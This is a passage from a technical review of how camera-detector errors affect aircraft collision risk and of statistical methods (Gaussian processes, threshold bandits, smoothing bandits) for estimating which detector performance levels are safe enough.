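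| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| Distance 12% too long | Time remaining appears 0.9 seconds longer |
| Closing speed 20% too low | Time remaining appears 1.6 seconds longer |
| Both | Time remaining appears 2.8 seconds longer |
| Ownship's pitch wrong by 1° | Relative altitude wrong by 17 m |
| Change of direction wrong by 2.1 milliradians per second | Predicted miss distance wrong by 16 m |

A camera can estimate distance from an aircraft's apparent size if the software is given the wingspan. Errors in that distance partly cancel in the estimate of time remaining. If every distance is 12% too long, the closing speed is also 12% too high, and the time remaining is wrong by only about 0.1 seconds. Even if the software misclassifies a Cessna as a Boeing 737, which has more than three times the wingspan, the time remaining is only 0.8 seconds too long. The same misclassification causes an altitude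 error that doesn't cancel: an intruder 10 m above the ownship would appear to be 33 m above it, just outside the NMAC limit of 100 ft, and the logic might not trigger a manoeuvre.

An error in direction can be worse because it can reverse which aircraft appears higher. With a pitch error of 1°, an intruder 10 m above the ownship can appear to be 7 m below it. The logic would then order a climb. The ownship has to climb 40 m to end up 100 ft above the intruder, whereas a descent of 20 m would have put it 100 ft below. At 1,500 ft/min, the extra 20 m takes 2.6 seconds, during which the two aircraft get 340 m closer.

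Stroeve shows a similar reversal with TCAS II. Two aircraft are in level flight, one 84 ft above the other. Without sensor errors, the upper one climbs, the lower one descends, and they pass 684 ft apart. In one run with sensor errors, the advisories are reversed, so the aircraft cross altitudes and pass 516 ft apart. They still have plenty of room because TCAS coordinates the two manoeuvres.

Closing speed takes time to measure. If each distance measurement has an independent error of 30 m, or 3% at 1,000 m, two measurements one second apart give a closing speed with an error of about 42 m/s. Fitting a line to six measurements over five seconds reduces this error to about 7 m/s, but at 130 m/s the intruder comes 650 m closer in that time. To have a good estimate by the time the intruder is 870 m away, the detector would have to find it at about 1.5 km, beyond the 1,000 m cut-off. A faster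 camera would reduce the time needed if the errors in successive images were independent.

The failure probabilities from the 2023 model leave out all these errors, so the total risk would probably be higher for an intruder without a transponder.

### Do false alarms affect collision risk?

Corso and colleagues say that false positives make the system less efficient but don't affect the risk of a collision. This is a reasonable simplification in their simulator because every encounter would be an NMAC without avoidance, so a false alarm can't make a safe encounter dangerous. Interrogation also protects the ownship from false alarms, because a cloud mistaken for an aircraft doesn't reply with a position.

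A false detection might help the avoidance logic in such a simulator. If any box in the image triggers an interrogation, a box on a cloud would give the logic the exact position of an intruder the detector had missed. A developer can prevent this by checking that the box overlaps the real intruder before passing on the intruder's position.

In flight, a system without interrogation could respond to a cloud by climbing into the path of another aircraft. A false alarm could also interfere with the response to a real one. If the detector mistakes a cloud below for an aircraft while a real aircraft is above, the logic might command a climb away from the cloud. The risk depends on how often the aircraft manoeuvres unnecessarily and how much traffic is nearby.

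The earlier aircraft has 10⁻⁴ would-be NMACs per flight hour and a required risk ratio of 0.025, so it is allowed 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ NMACs per hour. Suppose missed and late detections already use up this allowance. If false alarms also cause ten manoeuvres per hour, and one in a million of these leads to an NMAC, they add 10⁻⁵ NMACs per hour and raise the risk ratio from 0.025 to 0.125. The last two inputs, ten manoeuvres and one in a million, are invented, but the example shows that when the limit is strict, false alarms can add more risk than missed and late detections even if they rarely lead to an NMAC.

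Ten false alarms per hour would be a demanding target for these detectors. The baseline detector of Corso and colleagues had a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.38 on 1,000 images, which implies about 107 false boxes if each image shows one aircraft. If false boxes were equally common in flight, processing one image per second would produce almost 400 an hour. Some of these may be misplaced boxes around the real aircraft, and a tracker that waits for several consistent detections would remove many of the others. However, waiting also delays the response to a real intruder.

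False alarms also affect safety through the confidence threshold. Corso and colleagues note that a detector that reports aircraft more readily makes the system safer but probably also produces more false positives. They report precision to show that their safer detectors didn't improve safety this way. If users complain too much about nuisance alerts, a developer will be tempted to raise the threshold, which lowers the detection curve.

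A false-alarm rate per flight hour would therefore be a sensible fourth parameter. Developers should measure it on long recordings of ordinary flight, because most images in those recordings contain no aircraft.

### Richer error models

A more detailed error model can still be simple. For the risk calculations behind their training method, Corso and colleagues predicted misses with a neural network that has only 41 parameters. Its inputs are the difference in altitude and the time to loss of horizontal separation, and they fitted it to the baseline detector's results on 10,000 images. Unlike the three-number model, it captures the effect of intruders leaving the camera's view vertically. But a designer couldn't use its parameters as requirements, because none of them has a physical meaning.

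Modeling runs of misses takes only one more parameter, the probability that a miss follows a miss. If the earlier detector, which finds the intruder in half of all images, follows 90% of its misses with another miss, it misses five images in a row with probability 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or 0.33, rather than the 0.03 expected if misses were independent. Developers could estimate this probability by running the detector on sequences of rendered or recorded images. They should also check longer runs, because some intruders may stay hidden for the whole approach. The 90% rule predicts ten misses in a row in 19% of cases, but if half of all intruders are never visible, the true figure is at least 50%.

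For errors in distance or altitude, Stroeve's combination of a fixed bias and a varying jitter is a good starting point. The jitter follows a first-order autoregressive process:

e(t) = ρ × e(t − 1) + σ√(1 − ρ²) × z(t)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the jitter, ρ is the correlation between successive errors, and z(t) is a new random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The simulator adds the bias to e(t) at every step. Stroeve applies such models to transponders, ADS-B and radar, and takes most of the values from the equipment standards. Developers would have to measure these values for a camera.

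Correlation between distance errors can make the speed estimate more accurate. If the distance error has a σ of 30 m, two independent measurements one second apart give a closing speed with an error of 42 m/s, as calculated above. With a ρ of 0.9, the two errors largely cancel and the speed error falls to 13 m/s. A single rule such as "assume the worst correlation" therefore won't work for every part of the model.

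Small errors can also have uneven effects. Stroeve studied straight-line encounters in which sensor errors led to at least one NMAC. When these encounters were run repeatedly, the aircraft usually passed either less than 200 ft or about 1,000 ft or more apart, depending on which advisories they received.

Research on verifying control systems also uses simplified error models. Misailovic and Mitra build simple approximations of perception models from the system's safety requirements, data and an analysis of the software that uses the perception output. They then verify that the closed-loop system is safe when the approximation replaces the real model. But they say formally linking the approximation to the real model is well beyond current verification techniques. The same gap exists between η and a neural network, and for now only testing can narrow it.

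An error model can also help during operation. In *Safe Autonomy*, a master's thesis on self-driving, Miao identifies perception uncertainties in advance, then uses them to estimate risk in real time and adjust the car's control. In simulations of adaptive cruise control across different tracks and weather, this method reduced safety violations such as collisions and lane departures by 73%. An aircraft might similarly manoeuvre earlier when its detector is known to be unreliable.

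Each added parameter makes the search for safe combinations larger. The three parameters in the 2023 study give 3,528 combinations. Adding the persistence of misses, the distance error and the false-alarm rate, with five possible values each, would give 441,000. At 10,000 encounters per combination, a full search would take 4.4 billion simulated encounters.

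## Estimating the safe region with grids, Gaussian processes and threshold bandits

A full search uses most of its simulated encounters on designs that are clearly safe or unsafe after the first few dozen. If a design fails in five of its first ten encounters, its failure probability is almost certainly above 0.1, so another 9,990 encounters add nothing useful. Methods that choose each simulation based on earlier results can find most of a safe region with about a thousandth of the runs. How far engineers can trust the estimated region depends on the method's statistical model.

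### The problem in symbols

Katz and colleagues treat the simulator as a black box, which means that they run it and observe the outcomes without using its inner equations. Each run takes a design's performance characteristics η, simulates one episode with random elements and checks the result against a safety rule. P_fail(η) is the probability that a run breaks the rule, and the safe region is

I = {η : P_fail(η) < γ}

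A design enters the estimated region when

P(P_fail(η) < γ) > δ

where δ (delta) is the confidence level. P_fail describes how often encounters end badly, while the outer probability describes how sure the analyst is about P_fail. With δ at 0.95, on average no more than 5% of the accepted designs should be unsafe, provided that the model of the analyst's uncertainty is accurate.

Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) show in *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes* that the acceptance rule minimizes expected loss if accepting an unsafe design is δ/(1 − δ) times as bad as rejecting a safe one. At δ = 0.95, this ratio is 19. An engineer who considers a false acceptance a thousand times worse than a false rejection would need a δ of about 0.999, and would get a smaller region for the same number of runs.

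The search for the region follows a general loop:

```
beliefs = prior beliefs about P_fail
design  = a starting point
repeat until the budget of runs is spent:
    result  = simulate(design)
    beliefs = update(beliefs, design, result)
    design  = choose_next(beliefs)
return every design with P(P_fail < γ) > δ
```

The methods differ in how they represent beliefs, how they test a design for acceptance and how they choose the next design. The rule for choosing is called an acquisition function.

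### The pendulum and the cost of a grid

Katz and colleagues develop their methods on the camera-watched pendulum mentioned earlier, because it takes little compute to simulate and has only two performance characteristics, the standard deviations of the errors in angle and angular velocity. The errors are independent and normally distributed. Each run starts from a random state and fails if the pendulum tilts 45° or more from the vertical. The threshold γ is 0.1.

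The simplest method is to simulate every design on a grid. With 21 values for each of the two errors, the grid has 441 designs, and simulating each one 10,000 times takes 4.41 million runs. A third characteristic with 21 values would raise the total to about 93 million runs, and a fourth to almost 2 billion.

Katz and colleagues use the grid's results as the true safe region to judge faster methods. This is reasonable for most designs, but at a failure probability of 0.1, an estimate from 10,000 runs has a standard error of 0.003. The grid can therefore easily misclassify designs whose true failure probability is between about 0.094 and 0.106, and a faster method's "false acceptance" in that range may be correct.

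The grid is wasteful because designs need very different numbers of runs. Showing with 95% confidence that a design is below the threshold takes roughly 1.645² × p(1 − p)/(γ − p)² runs, where p is its true failure probability. With γ = 0.1:

| True failure probability | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 50 |
| 0.09 | about 2,200 |
| 0.099 | about 240,000 |

A grid with 10,000 runs per design therefore spends 200 times too many on the first design and far too few on the last.

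### Gaussian processes

Similar designs usually have similar failure probabilities, so simulating one design also gives information about its neighbours. A Gaussian process is a standard way to model this. It defines a probability distribution over functions, here P_fail as a function of the design, by assuming that the function's values at any set of designs follow a joint normal distribution.

The prior is what the model assumes before any simulation. Katz and colleagues set its mean to zero everywhere and describe the relationship between two designs with a kernel:

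k(η, η′) = exp(−(η − η′)ᵀW(η − η′)/(2ℓ²))

They print this formula without the minus sign, which would make designs more strongly related the further apart they are. They describe the opposite relationship, and Zanette and colleagues print the unweighted version of the kernel with the minus sign.

The matrix W puts the characteristics on comparable scales. In the aircraft problem, one grid step is 100 m in x₀ but only 0.02 in y₀, so without weights the distance between designs would depend almost entirely on x₀. The length parameter ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Two designs have a correlation of 0.99 at a weighted distance of 0.14ℓ, 0.61 at ℓ and 0.14 at 2ℓ.

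After some simulations, the model's mean and variance at a design η are

μ(η) = kᵀ(K + νI)⁻¹y

σ²(η) = k(η, η) − kᵀ(K + νI)⁻¹k

Here y lists the measured failure rates, K contains the kernel values between the simulated designs, k contains those between η and the simulated designs, and I is the identity matrix. The noise term ν is the variance of the error in a measured rate. A design passes if

μ(η) + βσ(η) ≤ γ

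where β is 1.645 for a δ of 0.95. This requires the upper end of the model's uncertainty range to be below the threshold.

In an invented example, engineers simulate one design 5,000 times and measure a failure rate of 4%. A second, unsimulated design has a correlation of 0.99 with the first. The model estimates its failure rate with a mean of 0.040 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so the test value is 0.27 and the design does not pass. The engineers then simulate a third design, at the same distance from the second but on the other side, and again measure 4%. The second design's standard deviation falls to 0.014 and its test value to 0.064, so it passes even though it has not been simulated.

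This makes Gaussian processes efficient, but it can also lead to errors. If the failure probability rises sharply between the two simulated designs, the model cannot detect the rise. Setting the length parameter too long makes this error more likely, but too short a length wastes simulation runs.

A prior mean of zero seems optimistic, since it means expecting no failures. It does little harm at first, because the prior standard deviation of 1 gives an unexplored design a test value of 1.645. The normal distribution also allows probabilities below 0 and above 1. Zanette and colleagues avoid this by modelling −log(y/(1 − y)), which can take any value. Batches with no failures need special treatment in both models, because the transformed value is infinite and, without the transformation, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero.

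### Choosing a design with MILE

Katz and colleagues choose the next design to simulate using maximum improvement in level-set estimation (MILE), a rule from Zanette and colleagues. For each candidate, MILE calculates how many designs the model would be expected to accept after simulating that candidate. Katz and colleagues then simulate the candidate with the largest expected increase.

The calculation doesn't require any trial simulations. The new standard deviation at every design depends on where the next simulation takes place but not on its result, and the new mean changes in proportion to the result. The expected number of accepted designs is therefore

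Σ Φ((γ − μ(η) − βσ₊(η))/s(η))

The sum covers all designs η, and Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. The standard deviation after the simulation is σ₊(η), and s(η) measures how much the mean at η is likely to move:

s(η) = |Cov(η, candidate)|/√(σ²(candidate) + ν)

Suppose a design has a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Its test value is 0.129, so it fails at γ = 0.1. Simulating it with a measurement error of 0.02 would reduce the standard deviation to 0.017, and the design would then pass if its mean fell to 0.073 or below. The probability of that is 0.38, which is the amount the design contributes to the sum. A design with a mean of 0.2 and the same uncertainty contributes almost nothing. Simulations therefore go mostly to designs just outside the accepted region, and the region grows outwards.

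Older rules try to locate the boundary. The straddle rule, which Bryan and colleagues proposed in 2005, picks the design with the highest value of 1.96σ − |μ − γ|, so it favours designs whose estimates are uncertain and close to the threshold. In tests on two artificial functions, Zanette and colleagues found that the straddle rule spread its early samples widely, while their own rule, MILE, identified more of the target region with few samples. They also tried an aircraft collision avoidance problem with errors in two angles, simulating 500 encounters for each design. A design had to keep the probability of an NMAC below about 0.27, which is their threshold converted back from the transformed scale. They show maps of the resulting regions but no scores, so the evidence for MILE on aircraft is limited.

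If the prior already accepts every design, no simulation can enlarge the region, and MILE may keep sampling the designs that look safest. Zanette and colleagues therefore recommend a robust version, RMILE, which gives every design a small minimum score proportional to its uncertainty. RMILE did better than MILE in both of their comparisons, and the difference was larger when they set the model's noise level to a tenth of the real one. The 2023 study describes its baseline as MILE, which lacks this safeguard.

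### Counting successes and failures

In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a player with a limited number of pulls has to learn which of several machines, or arms, pay out well. The usual goal is to find the best arm, but in a threshold bandit the goal is to find every arm whose average result passes a threshold. For a camera system, each design is an arm and each simulated run is a pull.

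Katz and colleagues model each design separately. If the failure probability is x, the probability of a particular sequence with p successes and q failures is

x^q × (1 − x)^p

Before any runs, they treat every value of x between 0 and 1 as equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the distribution after the runs is proportional to this prior multiplied by the expression above. The result is a beta distribution:

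P_fail ~ Beta(1 + q, 1 + p)

Its mean is (q + 1)/(p + q + 2). A design with 18 successes and 2 failures has a mean of 3/22, or 0.136, which is above its observed failure rate of 0.1 because the uniform prior pulls the estimate towards one half.

A design passes when at least a share δ of this distribution lies below γ. If all n runs succeed, the density is (n + 1)(1 − x)ⁿ, and the probability that P_fail is below γ is

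1 − (1 − γ)ⁿ⁺¹

Setting this to at least δ gives

n + 1 ≥ log(1 − δ)/log(1 − γ)

With δ = 0.95 and γ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 28.4, so n must be at least 28. Each failure raises the number of runs required:

| Failures seen | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 28 | about 3.0 million |
| 1 | 13 | 45 | about 4.7 million |
| 2 | 18 | 60 | about 6.3 million |

The thresholds in the two test problems are lenient enough that a few dozen runs can settle the clear cases. With a threshold of one in a million, even a design that never failed would need about two-thirds as many runs as the whole pendulum grid to confirm that it meets the threshold, and choosing more cleverly which designs to test can't reduce that number.

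### Which design gets the next run

Katz and colleagues adapt a rule called DKWUCB to choose among designs. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", a common approach that scores each arm by its estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality determines the size of the bonus.

In the adapted rule, each design's score starts from the probability that it is safe, F(γ), which is the share of its beta distribution below the threshold. The rule then adds one of three terms:

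- √(log(2/c)/(2N)) for a design with N runs that has not yet passed, where c is an adjustable constant;
- 1 for a design with no runs;
- minus infinity for a design that has already passed, so that it gets no more runs.

The design with the highest score gets the next run. With γ = 0.1 and c = 1, the value used for the pendulum, typical scores are:

| Results so far | Probability of being safe | Added term | Score |
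|---|---|---|---|
| No runs | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 20 runs, no failures | 0.89 | 0.13 | 1.02 |
| 2 runs, 1 failure | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 20 runs, 10 failures | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The score of a design that has had runs but has not passed always stays below 1.10, so all 441 designs get one run before any gets a second. After a design's third clean run, each further success raises its score, and the rule tends to keep choosing that design until it passes or fails. A failure after ten clean runs cuts the score from 0.87 to 0.52, and the next runs go to other designs.

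This rule concentrates the budget on designs that are likely to pass, but it never runs a design again after adding it to the region, so a design that passed by luck stays there. A design with a failure probability of 0.12 has about a 3% chance of getting through its first 28 runs without a failure and entering the region. Its total chance of wrongly passing is higher, because the rule checks after every run whether the design passes.

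For the pendulum, c is best understood as a setting for how much to explore. Lowering it from 1 to 0.05 would make the bonus 2.3 times as large. The bonus doesn't work as a confidence bound here, although it looks like one. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) explains that the inequality applies to the cumulative distribution of a measured quantity, such as the distance at which two aircraft pass. With N samples, the largest gap between the measured and true distributions exceeds √(log(2/c)/(2N)) with a probability of at most c. At c = 1, this is true of any gap, so it guarantees nothing. The adapted rule also adds the bonus to a belief about P_fail, whereas the inequality limits the error in a measured frequency.

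### The two methods at 5,000 runs

Katz and colleagues show both methods on the pendulum after 5,000 runs, about 0.1% of the grid's total:

| | Gaussian process with MILE | Threshold bandit with DKWUCB |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the safe region found | Most | Most |
| False acceptances | None | One, near the edge |
| Shape of the estimated region | Connected | More broken up |
| Runs per step | A fixed batch | One |

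The one false acceptance is weak evidence against the bandit. Each accepted design needs at least 28 runs and every other design gets at least one, so the bandit can accept at most 168 designs in 5,000 runs. A 5% error rate would allow up to eight false acceptances among 168. The illustration also covers only one search with each method, and another search could have reversed the result.

The regions differ in shape because the bandit learns about each design only from that design's own runs. A safe design with an early failure can therefore remain outside the region while all its neighbours are inside. Such holes would make the region hard to use as a specification, because a real detector will rarely fall exactly on a grid point. For designs between grid points, Katz and colleagues use the result for the nearest grid point, whereas the Gaussian process estimates safety there directly.

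The bandit can stop testing a design after any run, so it can use a few runs on a very poor design, 28 on an excellent one and thousands on one close to the threshold. The Gaussian process baseline uses the same number of runs for every evaluation, so 5,000 runs allow 50 evaluations in batches of 100 but only one in batches of 5,000.

Larger batches make it easier to identify safe designs near the border of the safe region, but they reduce efficiency. At a failure probability of 0.1, the failure rate measured over 100 runs has a standard error of 0.03, so a design judged only on its own batch would pass with a measured rate of up to about 6%. With 5,000 runs, that limit rises to about 9.3%. Katz and colleagues ran each method five times on the pendulum and aircraft problems until the results stopped changing. With 100 runs per evaluation, the Gaussian process could not determine whether designs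 near the border were safe and missed many safe ones, while 5,000 runs made it much less efficient.

Its results may still overstate its performance, because Katz and colleagues chose a length parameter of 0.1 by searching over possible values. They point out that such a search would usually take too much computation on a larger problem. They also found that the DKWUCB bandit was much more efficient at finding the safe region than picking designs at random.

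Fixed batches are a limitation of this baseline more than of Gaussian processes in general. Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues (2016), in *Truncated Variance Reduction*, introduced TruVaR, which can choose among measurements that differ in noise and computing time. A search could then use quick batches of 100 for clear cases and slow batches of 5,000 near the border. Letham and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, went further and used single pass-or-fail results, which they needed for experiments on human perception. Either method would have been a stronger competitor for the bandit. Katz and colleagues instead propose the smoothing bandit, which keeps single runs but shares counts among similar designs.

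### Guarantees for level-set estimation

Level-set estimation is the task of finding where an unknown function lies above or below a threshold. The straddle rule of 2005 had no theoretical guarantee, but Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, proved one for a similar method, LSE. LSE classifies a point once its whole uncertainty range is on one side of the threshold, give or take a tolerance, and then samples the most ambiguous of the remaining points. They proved that LSE finishes after a limited number of samples and that, with a chosen probability, the function's value at any misclassified point is within that tolerance of the threshold. They tested LSE on data about algae in a lake and delays in a computer network.

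The proof requires much wider uncertainty ranges than the 2023 study uses. For 441 designs and a 5% chance of any error, the ranges would extend 4.4 standard deviations either side of the mean at the first evaluation and 5.9 at the fiftieth, compared with 1.645 throughout in the 2023 study. The wider ranges cover all designs at once, but the 2023 rule gives 95% confidence only for each design separately, so an engineer can't use it to be 95% sure that the whole accepted region is safe.

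Gotovos and colleagues also assume that the function comes from a Gaussian process with a known kernel and that the measurement noise is normal. A failure probability always stays between 0 and 1, so it can't come from an ordinary Gaussian process, and nobody knows the right kernel in advance. These assumptions may still be close enough to be useful, but the 95% figure needs to be checked by experiment.

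Zanette and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for RMILE that doesn't depend on the kernel being right. If the search runs forever, it samples every design on the grid infinitely often. The search therefore can't get stuck permanently, but the guarantee doesn't limit the errors after 5,000 runs. Plain MILE lacks this guarantee.

Later work has improved the theory more than the measured performance. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Level Set Estimation* (2021) tested a new method on random functions over 200 points and found that it performed very similarly to TruVaR. A more recent level-set method would probably not have changed the comparison with the bandit much, unless it also allowed the number of runs to vary.

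### Guarantees for bandits

The name DKWUCB comes from work on a different problem. Abernethy, Amin and Zhu (2016), in *Threshold Bandit, With and Without Censored Feedback*, consider a courier company that must choose a route for each parcel and earns a reward only if the parcel meets its own deadline. A plane may be best for a tight deadline and a lorry for a loose one, so the best arm depends on the threshold. The inequality for whole distributions is useful here because the company sees each delivery time and can work out whether the route would have met any other deadline.

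Abernethy and colleagues prove that the expected regret of DKWUCB, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best route, grows only with the logarithm of the number of parcels. This guarantee doesn't carry over to the search for a safe region, and Katz and colleagues don't claim that it does. A company can keep regret low by using one excellent route without learning whether the others meet a standard, whereas a camera designer wants to know every option that meets it.

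The closer precedent is the thresholding bandit problem, a special case of a framework that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2014. In *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016) compare the problem to an exam that everyone above the pass mark passes, rather than a contest for a fixed number of places. They distinguish a fixed budget, where the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible in a given number of runs, from fixed confidence, where the aim is to reach a given reliability in as few runs as possible. The 2023 loop combines elements of both, with a fixed budget of runs and a fixed confidence for accepting each design.

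Their algorithm, APT, gives the next pull to the arm with the smallest value of

√N × (|m − τ| + ε)

where N is the number of pulls so far, m is the arm's average result, τ is the threshold and ε is a tolerance. An arm half as far from the threshold, counting the tolerance, ends up with about four times as many pulls. The difficulty of the whole problem is

H = Σ 1/(|μ − τ| + ε)²

where μ is an arm's true average. Locatelli and colleagues prove that the probability of misclassifying any arm outside the tolerance falls exponentially with the number of runs divided by H, and that no algorithm can do better than this by more than constant factors in the exponent.

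The bound given by the formula is too weak to be useful at these budgets. Suppose all 441 pendulum designs were 0.2 from the threshold, including the tolerance. H would then be 11,025, and the published bound on the error probability would fall below 5% only after about 3.7 million runs, nearly as many as the grid uses. At 5,000 runs, the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. The real problem is harder, because a safe design can't be more than 0.1 below a threshold of 0.1. APT would probably do far better in practice than its bound suggests, but a safety case couldn't cite the bound as evidence.

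APT also treats wrongly accepting a design and wrongly rejecting one as equally bad, and it accepts any arm whose average failure rate is below the threshold. A design with 99 failures in 1,000 runs would pass at γ = 0.1, although its true failure probability is almost as likely to be above the threshold as below it. The adapted DKWUCB rule lacks the proof, but its acceptance test requires a margin, which suits safety work better.

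Two later methods are closer to what a camera designer needs. *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret* (Tao, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) minimises the expected number of misclassified arms. With hundreds of designs, this is a more practical target than making no mistakes, because a few designs on the border will almost always be misclassified. *LinearAPT* (2024) extends APT to arms whose averages follow a linear formula, so pulling one arm gives information about the others. When the paper appeared, no one had established how close its fixed-budget performance is to the best possible. A single linear formula would also not fit a failure probability that changes slowly over one part of the design space and steeply over another.

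## How smoothing bandits share simulation results between similar designs

The smoothing bandit of Katz and colleagues runs one simulation at a time, like a plain threshold bandit, but it counts each result toward other designs too, giving less weight to less similar designs. A run with one camera therefore counts almost in full for a camera with nearly the same detection range.

### Adding up weighted counts

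Each design η has its own number of successes p and failures q. The smoothed counts p̂ and q̂ add up the results of all designs, weighted by the kernel k, which is 1 for the design itself and approaches 0 for distant ones:

p̂(η) = Σ k(η, η′) p(η′)

q̂(η) = Σ k(η, η′) q(η′)

The smoothed counts then replace the raw ones in the beta distribution:

P_fail(η) ~ Beta(1 + q̂, 1 + p̂)

In an invented example, a design has 5 successes and 1 failure of its own. A close neighbour with a weight of 0.6 has 10 successes, and a more distant one with a weight of 0.1 has 2 successes and 8 failures. The smoothed counts are 5 + 6 + 0.2 = 11.2 successes and 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 failures. The estimated failure probability is 2.8/15, or 0.19, compared with 0.25 from the design's own runs.

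The acceptance test and the DKWUCB rule for choosing the next design stay the same, except that both now use smoothed counts. The plain rule gives every design one run before any gets a second. With smoothing, each run also adds to the counts of nearby designs. Suppose the kernel's length parameter ℓ is two grid steps and the exploration constant c is 1. After a single run, a design one step away has a count of 0.88 and an exploration bonus of 0.63, while a design five steps away has a count of 0.04 and a bonus of 2.8. The early runs therefore spread across the grid, and the method doesn't need to run every design.

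### Why interpolation gives false confidence

Linear interpolation is a simpler way to estimate results for designs between the tested ones. Katz and colleagues reject it because it produces confident estimates for designs that nobody has simulated.

Suppose one design, at position 0, has 45 successes and 5 failures, and another, at position 1, has 20 successes and 30 failures. Interpolating the counts gives the design halfway between them 32.5 successes and 17.5 failures, as if it had had 50 runs of its own. Kernel smoothing gives it fewer:

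| Method | Runs credited to the middle design | Estimated failure probability | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 50 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Smoothing, ℓ = 0.25 | 13.5 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Smoothing, ℓ = 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

The failure rate rises from 10% to 60% between the two tested designs, but the data aren't enough to tell where. A standard deviation of 0.07 is therefore far too small. With a length of 0.15, the estimate is close to the uniform distribution the method starts from, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. At a threshold γ of 0.3, a uniform distribution gives a confidence of only 0.3 that the design is safe, so designs far from any data don't pass.

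The protection depends on the length parameter. If ℓ is too long, smoothing also credits the middle design with too many runs.

### Accepting a design without running it

With γ = 0.3 and no failures, the confidence that a design is safe is 1 − 0.7^(s + 1), where s is its smoothed number of successes. A design with no runs of its own and one neighbour with 10 successes at a weight of 0.6 gets 6 smoothed successes, for a confidence of 1 − 0.7⁷, or 0.92. This is below the required 0.95, so the design does not pass. A second neighbour with the same results and weight raises the count to 12 and the confidence to 1 − 0.7¹³, or 0.99, so the design passes.

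A bandit without smoothing would have needed at least eight runs to accept the design. Smoothing saves many runs in a region with hundreds of safe designs, most of them surrounded by other safe designs.

Now suppose the untested design actually fails in 40% of encounters and its two neighbours each fail in 5%. The probability that both neighbours complete ten runs each without a failure is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, in which case the unsafe design passes with a stated confidence of 0.99. If the method had tested the design directly, the probability of eight runs without a failure would have been 0.6⁸, or 1.7%.

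This is less likely when the untested design lies between its neighbours, because the failure probability usually changes steadily in one direction. The risk is greater at the edge of the safe region, where both neighbours may be better than the untested design. One might have a longer detection range and the other a higher detection rate at close range. The kernel measures only how far apart designs are, so a success with a better camera counts as much as a success with a worse one. Engineers would treat these results differently, because a camera should be safe if a worse one is, but may not be safe just because a better one is.

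Smoothing can help correct a mistaken acceptance. A plain bandit never revisits an accepted design, but in a smoothing bandit, later failures at neighbouring designs can lower confidence in that design. If an untested design is credited with 12 successes and other neighbours add four failures at a weight of 0.5, confidence in it falls from 0.99 to 0.87. The design then drops out of the safe region and can get simulation runs of its own. This only helps if the method keeps sampling nearby, and it stops once all the neighbours have passed.

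### Learning how far to share

The right length varies across the design space. Where the failure probability is almost constant, results from one design are good evidence about distant designs, but near a steep rise, even results from the next design on the grid can be misleading. Katz and colleagues therefore use the simulation results to estimate a separate length for each design.

They ask how well the smoothed counts at a given length predict the design's own results. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a length ℓ given the data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observed results if ℓ were correct:

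P(ℓ | data) ∝ P(p | ℓ, N) × P(ℓ)

where p is the design's own number of successes in N runs. If its true success probability were θ, the probability of p successes would follow the binomial formula:

P(p | θ, N) = C(N, p) × θᵖ(1 − θ)^q

C(N, p) is the number of ways to order p successes among N runs. Nobody knows θ, but the smoothed counts give it a beta distribution. Averaging the binomial formula over this distribution gives the beta-binomial likelihood:

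P(p | ℓ, N) = C(N, p) × B(p̂ + p + 1, q̂ + q + 1)/B(p̂ + 1, q̂ + 1)

B(a, b) is the beta function, the integral of θ^(a − 1)(1 − θ)^(b − 1) over θ from 0 to 1. The smoothed counts p̂ and q̂ depend on the length ℓ, so the likelihood does too. The method calculates the likelihood for a list of possible lengths and scales the results to add up to 1, which treats all the lengths as equally likely beforehand.

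The method then averages the beta distributions for all the lengths, weighting each by the probability of its length, and applies the acceptance test to the average. This is more cautious than using only the most likely length, because a short length that remains plausible keeps the confidence down.

The next example reuses the two neighbours with 10 successes each. The list contains only two lengths, a long one that gives each neighbour a weight of 0.6 and a short one that gives each almost no weight.

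| Design's own results | Likelihood, short length | Likelihood, long length | Probability of long length | Confidence that design is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No runs | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.65 |
| 4 successes | 0.56 | 0.81 | 59% | 0.93 |
| 2 successes, 2 failures | 0.29 | 0.12 | 30% | 0.39 |

The last row shows the benefit of learning the length. With the long length alone, a design that failed in half its own runs would have a confidence of 0.92, and a third neighbour with 10 successes would raise it to 0.98, enough to pass. Learning the length cuts the confidence to 0.39 because the design's own failures are evidence that its neighbours' results are poor predictors of its own.

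The method cannot learn which length to trust for a design with no runs, as in the first row, because there are no results to predict and every length gets a likelihood of 1. Whether such a design passes depends entirely on the list of lengths. In this example, the long length would need a prior probability of about 94% for the design to pass untested. If the list has many short lengths, most designs need some runs of their own, which reduces the saving. Without any short lengths, untested designs are as exposed as they are with a fixed kernel.

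Katz and colleagues show the learned lengths for the pendulum observed by a camera, using 100 possible values of ℓ and 50,000 runs. The lengths were short where the failure probability changed quickly and long in a band where it changed roughly linearly, because neighbours with lower failure probabilities on one side balance those with higher ones on the other.

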